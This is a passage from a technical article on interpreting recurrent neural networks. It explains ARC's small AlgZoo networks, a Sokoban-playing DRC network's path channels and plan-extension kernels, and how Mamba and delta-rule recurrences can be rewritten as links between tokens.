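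$$\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1})$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the accumulated error is 0.02 if $a$ is 0.5, 1 if $a$ is 1, and about 1,378 if $a$ is 1.1. A researcher who checks the account one step at a time, starting each step from the network's true state, will not see this error build up. To see it, the researcher has to run the account on its own states from the beginning.

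### A network with ten parameters

A clean test of the argument requires a network small enough to list every weight, trained on a task with an exact answer. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC, which develops mathematical methods for explaining neural networks, spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, that is the first position.

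The networks have one layer and use the ReLU update above. After the last input, an output matrix turns the state into one logit per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest logit. A network with $d$ neurons and $n$ inputs has $d$ input weights, $d^2$ recurrent weights and $nd$ output weights. ARC analysed three of the networks and built a more accurate version of each by hand, measuring accuracy on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

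| Neurons | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

With two inputs, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. The handmade version has two neurons, $p$ and $q$, which it updates as follows:

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - p_{t-1} + q_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1} - q_{t-1} - x_t)$$

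The logit for the first position is $p - q$, and the logit for the second is $q - p$. At least one of the neurons is always zero, so together they store a single signed number, $p - q$. Each step subtracts this number from the new input. Starting from zero, an input of 3 gives 3, and an input of 1 then gives $1 - 3 = -2$. The logits are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

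The same weights thus store a number at the first step and compare two numbers at the second. "Subtract the stored number from the input" correctly describes both steps. But after a third input the stored number would be $x_3 - x_2 + x_1$, which doesn't determine how the three inputs rank, so the same subtraction amounts to a comparison only at the second step.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy sizes. The difference between its two logits is $a_1 x_1 - a_2 x_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of these regions, the coefficients differ in the direction that keeps the answer right. In the other two, they must be equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only in a thin wedge where the two inputs are almost the same. The size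 of the wedge implies one error in $2\pi \times 2048 \approx 13{,}000$ sequences, very close to the rate ARC measured.

ARC judges whether this is a full understanding by adding up how surprising its findings would be in an untrained network. A check that could have gone either way counts as one bit, and an agreement to one part in 2,048 counts as 11. The signs and rough sizes of the weights add 14 bits, the comparisons in the four safe regions add 4, and the two near-equalities add 22. The explanation is complete if the total of 40 bits is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks this is plausible, since training probably had to push the coefficients together to reach such a low error rate.

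The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one by one becomes infeasible for longer sequences. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC already had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and is less certain that it fully understands the result.

### A running maximum, proved by induction

For the network with 432 parameters, ARC looked instead for groups of neurons with simple weights. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Once ARC had rescaled the neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes, the weights of this pair were close to whole numbers. With the rounded weights, the updates are

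$$n_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

where the primes mark values after the new input $x$. The sum of the two neurons, $m = n_2 + n_4$, is always the largest number so far, or zero if every input has been negative. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

- Before the first input, both neurons are zero, so $m = 0$.
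- Suppose $m$ is the running maximum when $x$ arrives. Neuron 2 becomes $m$, which ReLU leaves alone because it's never negative. Neuron 4 becomes $x - m$ if $x$ is a new maximum and 0 otherwise. The new sum is therefore $x$ if $x$ is a new maximum and $m$ if it isn't.

The inputs 3, 1 and 5 show the two neurons at work.

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
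| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum from before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it.

This is a step-shared circuit in the full sense. The proof covers sequences of any length, including untested lengths. In a graph unrolled over ten steps, the same mechanism has 46 edges, ten from the inputs to neuron 4 and 36 between the two neurons at successive steps. A search that returned all 46 would have found the right circuit, but a reader would still have to work out that it computes a maximum.

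Patching single sequences gives more confusing results. Setting both neurons to zero after the second input leaves the final maximum at 5 for the sequence 3, 1, 5, but lowers it from 5 to 3 for 5, 1, 3. Both results are correct. The induction explains why they differ, since the state link after the second input affects the final maximum only if the largest number came before it.

ARC then found three more neurons that build on this pair:

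$$n_6' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - x), \qquad n_7' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x)$$

$$n_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x)$$

Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest input. Neuron 6 holds the same quantity, except that its maximum leaves out the input just before the latest one, and neuron 1's maximum leaves out the input two places before the latest. After the inputs 3 and 1, neuron 7 is $3 - 1 = 2$. Neuron 6 is 0, because without the 3 the largest number is 1. The gap between them shows that the largest number arrived one step earlier. If the next input is 5, all three neurons are zero, since no earlier number exceeds it.

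These leave-one-out maxima are useful because removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The handmade 22-neuron network computes all ten leave-one-out maxima for a sequence of ten numbers and uses them to reach 99% accuracy.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it must do something else, at least in part. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC couldn't explain have strong connections to many others, so they can't be isolated in small groups. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade version. The whole analysis uses rounded weights, and the rounding errors matter more for neurons that build on other neurons.

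Rounding the weights could hide a mistake. Suppose neuron 2 kept 98% of the running maximum at each step, which was rounded to 100%. If a sequence starts with a 3 and continues with eight small numbers, the stored maximum falls to about 2.55, so a last input of 2.7 would look like a new maximum. The inductive proof would still be valid for the rounded weights, but those weights define a slightly different network.

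### The remaining eleven neurons

Readers took up the challenge in replies to the post. One found that the input neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the state is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This formula fits the recorded values with an $R^2$ of 0.992.

ARC's leave-one-out neurons are a special case of the formula. If the number that neuron 6 leaves out is the largest, the neuron receives the second-largest number with a weight of 1 and nothing from the largest. Otherwise, it receives the largest with a weight of 1 and nothing from the second-largest. The formula also includes neuron 8, which wasn't among ARC's five. The same formula applies at every step, but only because it includes a clock that counts the steps since the last maximum. It describes what the neurons compute better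 than it explains how the model's weights produce that computation.

Martin Keane studied the whole network and found that almost every ablation he tried greatly reduced accuracy. He concluded that the network uses all its neurons. This is evidence against the premise that a small faithful circuit exists, at least when the nodes are single neurons.

Keane made more progress by simplifying the inputs. When he set all but the two largest numbers in each sequence to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight. With only two numbers present, the patterns of active neurons (the matrices $D_t$) are also fairly stable, and he could multiply the steps together into a single linear map. The map is different for each ordered pair of positions that the two numbers can occupy. Ten positions give 90 such pairs, so this description uses 90 linear maps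 for one set of weights.

Keane compared the maps by their spectral radius, the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue, which indicates how strongly a map can stretch a state. The maps fell into two groups. The radius was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it came second. He concluded that the two cases involve quite different dynamics, a difference that averaging over sequences would blur.

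Still, the 90 maps may not need separate explanations. Keane found that the state moves along a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert its angle on the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter as large indicates which of the two numbers came first. When the largest number came first, three directions in the output accounted for 94 to 98% of the variation in the logits, and when the order was reversed, one direction accounted for 87 to 93%. These results suggest that a compact account of the network might exist, although it would describe directions that run across many neurons rather than individual neurons and edges.

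Keane admitted that his own description was lengthy and included "a fair amount of hand waving". It also leaves out the hardest part, which is why the network gets nearly one in twenty ordinary sequences wrong. He analyzed the case where eight of the ten inputs are set to zero, and the network makes no mistakes there.

### Predicting accuracy without running the network

ARC considers its own account incomplete because it doesn't yield the network's accuracy of 95.3%. By ARC's standard, explaining why a network performs well means deducing an estimate of its accuracy from the weights, called a mechanistic estimate. This estimate should be at least as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

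Sampling is hard to beat. Running the network on $N$ random sequences gives an expected squared error of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy. For this network, 1,000 sequences typically give an answer within about 0.7 percentage points, and 10,000 within about 0.2. Since a bad method might hit the right number by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

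The induction over steps already allows small estimates of this kind without running the network. Neuron 4 is positive after the last input only if that input is a new maximum above zero. Each of the ten inputs is equally likely to be the largest, so with the rounded weights this should happen in just under 10% of sequences. Estimating the overall accuracy would need similar reasoning about all 16 neurons and how they vary together.

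ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses an example to explain what makes an estimate mechanistic. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, which gives about a million possible inputs, and a first analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then evaluates 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100 divided by about a million, or roughly 0.0001, because its analysis gives no reason why the untested inputs should resemble the tested ones. Even if the network does always return 1, the estimator can use that fact only after finding an explanation for it.

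ARC accepts this strictness because it wants to predict failures too rare to show up in samples. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Detecting it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs. An explanation of this structure can be no larger than roughly the size of the network. It also has to support answers to randomly chosen questions about the network, since otherwise it could just state the one correct number.

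One could object that this asks for more than understanding requires. A mechanic can understand an engine without calculating from the blueprints how often it will stall. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field's aim as producing explanations that, among other things, identify causal mechanisms and can be proved wrong. The account of neurons 2 and 4 arguably meets both conditions, since it specifies how they produce the running maximum, and one can test it by changing an input or a state and comparing the result with the prediction.

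The objection is convincing for parts of a network. For this network as a whole, though, the explanation also falls short of more modest standards, such as matching the network's behaviour. The handmade version is right on 99% of sequences and the trained network on 95.3%, so the two must give different answers on at least 3.7% of sequences, and the handmade version fails to reproduce most of the trained network's mistakes. Comparing the two accuracies is enough to show this, without a mechanistic estimate.

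An explanation can also meet ARC's standard without being understandable to people. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and that an algorithm would read it instead of a person. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". A good estimate would show that an explanation leaves out little that affects accuracy, but a short inductive proof is more useful than a precise number for helping people follow the explanation.

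So far ARC has beaten sampling mainly on networks without learned structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* covers multilayer perceptrons, which pass their input through a series of layers without recurrence. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its method tracks how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The paper behind this result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match any estimation procedure if they can draw on the history of the network's training. The paper calls this conjecture bold, since it would make it possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

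The method relies on random weights, and it doesn't track the patterns that training creates. Its theoretical guarantee is for networks much wider than they are deep, but the 432-parameter recurrent network, once unrolled, is 16 neurons wide and ten layers deep. All ten layers also share one matrix, so they can't be treated as separate random draws.

By late September 2026, ARC had announced a contest to improve its estimates for random networks but had posted no solution for the 432-parameter network. In a 2026 personal account of ARC's research, one of its researchers wrote that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's executive director is confident that explanations exist for all computational phenomena. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives less than even odds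 that they can be found with little more effort than it took to train the network.

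## A planning network explained through its repeated weights

Repeated weights can also make a network easier to explain. The best example is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the largest one ARC analysed. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies where the network's state holds its planned moves and which weights build the plan. Most of the paper's account describes a step-shared circuit, in which a few patterns of weights do the same job at every step.

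### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a grid until every box is on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good and may make the level unsolvable. The levels in this research have 10 × 10 squares with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. In training, the network gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. Training was model-free, meaning the network had no explicit model of the game to plan with and learned from these rewards alone.

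Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed the architecture, the deep repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They wanted a general-purpose network that could learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state is laid out like the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for each square of the 10 × 10 board. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours using 3 × 3 grids of weights, called kernels, which are the same for every square.

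Researchers have most closely studied the version called DRC(3,3), which has three ConvLSTM layers and runs them three times, or for three "ticks", per move. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so nine layers of computation precede every move. After the third tick, a feedforward network converts the last layer's output into a move up, down, left or right.

The network therefore reuses the same kernels across squares, ticks and moves. Unrolling a 30-move level gives 90 copies of the three-layer stack. The 96 channels hold 9,600 numbers at each tick, so the unrolled graph has 864,000 state nodes, counting each number as a node.

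An LSTM layer has two kinds of state, a cell state meant to serve as its long-term memory and a hidden state that it passes to other layers. In this network the hidden state matters much more. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels.

### What probes had found

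Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had trained this network for their earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. It has 1.29 million parameters and solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. It solves 81.3% if it processes the starting position for six extra steps before it may move, so the extra computation is evidently useful.

Researchers trained probes, simple models that predict a label from a network's internal values. One probe used the network's state at a given square to predict which way a box would next leave that square, if at all. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Its predictions also grew longer and more accurate while the network was waiting.

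The probe also helped explain why the network sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, even though it loses points for every move. On hard levels, the probe's accuracy score (F1, which is 100% for perfect predictions) was 51% at the start of such circles, compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes, and it improved faster while the network circled. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start of an episode removed about three quarters of the early circles. Most of them therefore seem to be a way to gain time to plan.

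*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies similar probes to another DRC(3,3) network. A probe given only one square's state did almost as well as one also given the states of the eight neighbours, which means the network stores its plan for a square at that square. Bush and colleagues then drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows and saw chains grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They concluded that the network was doing something like bidirectional search, in which a planner works from both ends until the two paths meet.

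They also used the probes to change the plan. In levels designed with a short and a long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of levels and push a box along it in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

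These results are good evidence that the network has a plan and acts on it, but they don't show how it builds the plan, because several algorithms could produce the same picture of growing arrows. The 2024 study also looked for a value attached to each candidate plan and found none, so it concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare plans and choose the best.

### Path channels

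For the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them by what they mark.

| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 20 |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| Next move, marked on the player's square | 4 |
| Next move, marked across the whole board | 4 |
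| Positions of objects, mainly targets | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three types are the path channels, 59 in all. In a "box right" channel, a strong value on a square means a box on that square will be pushed right. A path is a chain of such values on neighbouring squares. The network needs no extra memory for a long path, because each square stores only its own part.

This scheme creates a conflict when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network resolves this with separate short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose one box will soon go right from a square, and another will later go down from it. The short-term "right" channel holds the first move and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel holds the second move. Once the first box has gone, the suppression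 ends and the second move passes into the short-term "down" channel.

The network turns the plan into an action in a few more steps. The player has to stand above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies a "box down" channel into a "player down" channel, shifted up by one square. Other channels pick out the planned direction at the player's current square, and a pooling operation then spreads that direction over the whole board so the output network can use it.

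### How the kernels extend and prune a path

The first weights to act on the picture of the board start short chains. They mark squares leading away from a box and squares leading towards a target. The recurrent kernels do the rest. In simplified form, and without turns, the update for a "box right" channel is

$$R_{\text{new}}(x) = g\big(a\,R(x) + b\,R(x-1) + b\,R(x+1) - k\,D(x) + s(x)\big)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the channel's value on square $x$, and $x-1$ and $x+1$ are the squares to the left and right. $D(x)$ is the value of the competing "box down" channel, and $s(x)$ is a signal from the board that is negative at obstacles. The weights $a$, $b$ and $k$ are positive, and $g$ squashes the result into a fixed range. The real network spreads this computation over four gates and several channels.

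The term with $x-1$ extends a path forwards, since a box that moves right from one square arrives at the next. The term with $x+1$ extends a path backwards from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call the weights in these terms plan-extension kernels. Separate kernels start a turn by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's, but they are weaker, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.

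The same kernels also prune paths. When a path runs into a wall, the wall puts a negative value at the path's end, and the kernels pass that value back along the path just as they pass positive ones. This erases the path square by square and lets other routes grow, so the network doesn't need a separate circuit for backtracking.

The term with $D(x)$ makes directions compete. If a box could go right or down, the short-term channels for those two directions subtract from each other, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. Long-term channels don't compete this way, so they can keep a later move for the same square.

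An earlier study from the same line of research, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, found a simpler version of this behaviour in a network trained on 9 × 9 mazes and then run for 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze. The network appeared to spread positive values from the start and the goal and negative values from dead ends. But the evidence was a series of pictures of the network's output, with no analysis of the weights.

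### One small grid

A box B has to reach the target T on this board. Dots are floor, # is wall, letters a to e label floor squares, and walls surround the board.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  B  a  b  #
.  c  #  #  #
.  d  e  T  #
```

The box can go right to b, where it would be stuck, or down to d and then right to the target. The table shows which squares are active in each channel if every update moves a value by one square. It leaves out stray values on squares the box never visits, such as the one to the left of d.

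| Update | "Box right" | "Box down" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B, e | B |
| 1 | B, a, d, e | B, c |
| 2 | B, a, b, d, e | B, c |
| 3 | B, a, d, e | B, c |
| 4 | B, d, e | B, c |
| 5 | d, e | B, c |

At the start, both directions are active on the box's square. Square e is active in the "right" channel because a box pushed right from there lands on the target. In the first update, the forward kernels extend the two chains from the box to a and c, and the backward kernel extends the target's chain from e to d. This completes the correct path, which goes down from B and c, then right from d and e.

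In the second update, the wrong path reaches b. The "down" chain would also spread to d, but the wall below cancels it. The wall to the right of b then sends a negative value back, which erases the wrong path at b, a and finally B. In the real network, competition between the two directions on B would probably erase the wrong path sooner, because the downward path also gets support from the target's end.

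With three layers and three ticks, the network could in principle extend a path by nine squares before every move, but it is slower in practice. On a 20 × 20 level, the paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. This slowness could explain the circling before hard levels, since a long route needs more updates than the network has before its first move.

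In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found something similar in other recurrent Sokoban networks, which ran their layers only once per move. A two-layer network started with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves, and both played almost equally well. This is consistent with each layer adding a little to a plan that carries over to the next move. However, these results come from probes and don't show which weights are responsible.

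### Testing the mechanism

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the channels' long-term memory. At each move, they replaced the channels' values with those the network would have computed from an empty state, given only the previous picture of the board. The channels could still carry out short computations but kept no information from earlier pictures.

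| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row matters most because it rules out the explanation that the path channels do more damage only because there are more of them. The last row shows the other channels still carry some information the network needs.

In the next test, the researchers overwrote channels according to their labels to change the plan. They used 10,000 moves from ordinary levels and counted a success if they could get the network to make at least one different move they had chosen.

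| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Player paths | 53.2% |
| Box paths, with the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Player paths, with the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning because those channels come just before the output. The scores for box paths are better evidence, but they are only slightly above the probe's score, and the margins of error overlap. Reading individual channels therefore gave about as much control over boxes as probing had, but much more control over the player. The player's paths still score lower than the boxes' because they have little influence while the player is pushing a box.

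Other tests targeted the kernels. On a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one within two moves. When the researchers set the weights between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active, as expected from the competition term. On a 20 × 20 level with a dead end, they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the planned path went through the wall.

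They repeated the wall test on 512 levels, at places where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term channels. They attribute the lower rate to negative values in short-term channels also serving other purposes, such as the competition between directions. That is plausible, but it means backtracking accounts for only about half of the short-term cases in this test.

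They also examined four more networks with the same architecture, trained from different random weights. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 plan and next-move channels in each. All four had both short-term and long-term channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most showed clear competition between directions. The structure therefore recurs across training runs, although the automatic labels have an F1 score of only 73.7% against the manual ones on box and player channels.

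### What reading the weights added

Examining the weights revealed the comparison that the 2024 study had failed to find. That study looked for a value for each whole plan. But the network compares directions on single squares, and the strength of a path channel represents both the plan and its rating, so a probe for whole plans could easily miss the comparison.

This rating differs from the training reward, which favoured short solutions by penalizing every move. The strength of a path doesn't measure its length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two unfinished paths in its state, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both were two squares from the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer one had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network favours the path that connects first, which in ordinary play is usually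 the shorter one because paths grow one square at a time.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore consider the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal search. Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one defines the term. The network builds several partial paths and keeps the strongest, but it never represents a complete future board or gives a whole plan a single score. The conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), describes the algorithm more cautiously as "planning-like".

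The most practical result is an explanation of why the network fails on some larger boards. The 2024 study had already replaced the output network, which only accepts 10 × 10 boards, with a small probe that works at any size. The modified network solved some much larger levels but failed on simple zig-zag corridors once the board reached 16 × 16, however long it waited. It failed because the values in the path channels fade as a path grows, and beyond 10 to 15 squares they are too weak to extend it further.

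Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end, which it had previously solved only at 20 × 20. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

A rough calculation shows why the result is so sensitive to the factor. Suppose each extension passes on 85% of a value. After 30 squares, less than 1% is left. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, so the value holds steady over long distances. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, and every value, including those on wrong paths, grows until the squashing function limits it. The step-shared description of each update is still correct, but whether a path survives 30 updates depends on the exact size of the weights, and a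 researcher who knew only that the kernels "extend paths" would expect the network to handle corridors of any length.

### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter most on difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect moves only through the short-term path channels, so they treat them as heuristics that influence which path wins. But they can't say what these heuristics are, what makes the network leave one box halfway and move another, or why shifting the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. Their account explains how paths grow and compete better than why one path wins over another on a hard board.

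The labels are approximate. When the researchers predicted each channel's values from the objects on the board and the future moves, the correlation was 66% for box channels and 48% for channels that combine directions. They consider these figures lower bounds because a linear prediction misses abandoned paths and gradual changes. The unlabelled channels reached 40%, which suggests they also hold some information about future moves.

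The clean kernels are also averages over many channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues looked at individual kernels between "box down" channels, many showed the ideal pattern, but most did not. Averaging may remove noise, or it may hide other functions of the individual kernels. One way to find out would be to write the described algorithm as a program and measure how often its moves match the network's. The existing tests remove or change one part at a time, so they can show that a part matters but not that the parts together are enough to produce the network's behavior.

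Finding the mechanism also took a great deal of human work, and AI systems have so far automated only the easier parts. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but no internet access. On average, the agents recovered 8.3 of the original study's 11 main findings. They were best at finding what the state represents and worse at changing the plan or explaining how it forms, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the most capable, so newer agents may get further.

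It's unclear how far this success would extend to other recurrent networks. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but again only with probes. Sokoban also suits this kind of analysis unusually well. Its rules are local, since what happens to a box depends on the squares next to it, and a convolutional network processes every square in the same way. Once researchers had corrected for small shifts, they could lay a channel over the board and see where a path began, turned and stopped. They couldn't do this with the state of a Mamba layer, because its entries don't correspond to places.

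## Reading a linear recurrence as links between tokens

The numbers in a Mamba layer's state don't correspond to token positions, but the update is linear in the state. Researchers can therefore eliminate the state from the equations and calculate how much each earlier token adds to each later output. The result is a table of links between tokens, much like a transformer's attention weights.

### Multiplying out the recurrence

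Take one channel, start with an empty state, and substitute each update into the next:

$$h_1 = B_1 x_1$$
$$h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2$$
$$h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3$$

Each step multiplies everything already in the state by a new $A$ and adds one write. Reading the state with $C_t$ gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad w_{t,s} = C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s$$

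Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived these weights for Mamba and gave them their name in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. The layer's direct term $D x_t$ adds $D$ to each token's link with itself.

The product starts at $A_{s+1}$ because $A_s$ acts on the old state, before token $s$ writes to it. Two later papers that use these weights, *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) and *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* (2026), print the product starting one step too early, at $A_s$. The mistake is visible in a token's link to its own output, which should be $C_s B_s$ because the write has had no time to fade.

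An example with three tokens and a one-number state confirms this. Let $C_3 = 2$.

| Token | $A$ | $B$ | $x$ | Link to output 3 | Contribution | Contribution if the product starts at $A_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Total | | | | | 13.2 | 10 |

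Running the recurrence step by step gives the states 5, 4.5 and 6.6, and an output of 13.2. The correct links add up to this output, while the others add up to less.

Unlike attention weights, these links can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. A real Mamba channel has 16 numbers in its state, so each link is a sum of 16 such products, some of which may cancel. The 370-million-parameter Mamba has 48 layers of 2,048 channels, so a single prompt produces 98,304 tables, one per channel. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get one readable map per layer, but then a positive link in one channel can cancel a negative link in another.

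The formula also shows how Mamba differs from attention. Since $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, the fading between two tokens depends only on the sum of the step sizes after the first token:

$$A_t \cdots A_{s+1} = \exp\big(A\,(\Delta_{s+1} + \dots + \Delta_t)\big)$$

With $A = -1$ and ten steps of size 0.1, about 37% of the write remains. If one of those ten steps has size 3 instead, only 2% remains. A single token can therefore weaken every link from the tokens before it to the tokens after it.

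In older state-space models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same at every step, so the link is $C A^{t-s} B$ and depends only on the distance between the two tokens. One list of numbers therefore describes the layer for every text and every position. Mamba needs a new table of links for every text. It uses the same rule at every step to compute the step size, the write and the read from the tokens, but the table doesn't contain that rule.

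### Mamba-2 and the delta rule

Mamba-2 fades the whole state by a single number $a_t$, which can move to the front of the product:

$$w_{t,s} = (a_t \cdots a_{s+1})\,(C_t^\top B_s)$$

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, show that this is a form of linear attention, with $C_t$ as the query, $B_s$ as the key and $x_s$ as the value. The fading factors form a mask. For three tokens it is

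$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ a_2 & 1 & 0 \\ a_3 a_2 & a_3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The full table is $L \circ (C B^\top)$, where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. If every $a_t$ is 1, the layer is ordinary linear attention. Mamba-2 uses one table for each group of channels, typically 64 or 128, so there are far fewer tables to inspect. The original Mamba can't be written as $L \circ (C B^\top)$ because the 16 numbers in a channel's state fade at different rates, so no single mask covers them all.

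Dao and Gu also prove that the size of the state limits how varied the links from one block of tokens to a later block can be. For example, the links from the first 100 tokens to the next 100 fill 10,000 entries of the table, but with a 16-number state, this part of the table has rank at most 16, so every row is a mixture of the same 16 rows. Softmax attention has no such limit. Writes to the state can interfere with one another because all the links run through the same few numbers.

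The delta rule complicates the algebra further. In Gated DeltaNet, each step multiplies the old state by $G_t = \alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ before adding the new key-value pair. Multiplying out the updates gives the weight of token $s$'s value in the output at $t$:

$$w_{t,s} = \beta_s\, q_t^\top\, G_t G_{t-1} \cdots G_{s+1}\, k_s$$

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives the version without the gate $\alpha_t$. The link is still one number, but each factor $G$ is now a full matrix that mixes the directions of the key, and the result depends on the order of the factors.

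Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value $v_1$, the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value $v_2$, and all gates are 1. Before the second token arrives, a query of (0, 1) retrieves nothing from the first. The second write then changes the first key as follows:

$$(I - k_2 k_2^\top)\,k_1 = (1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

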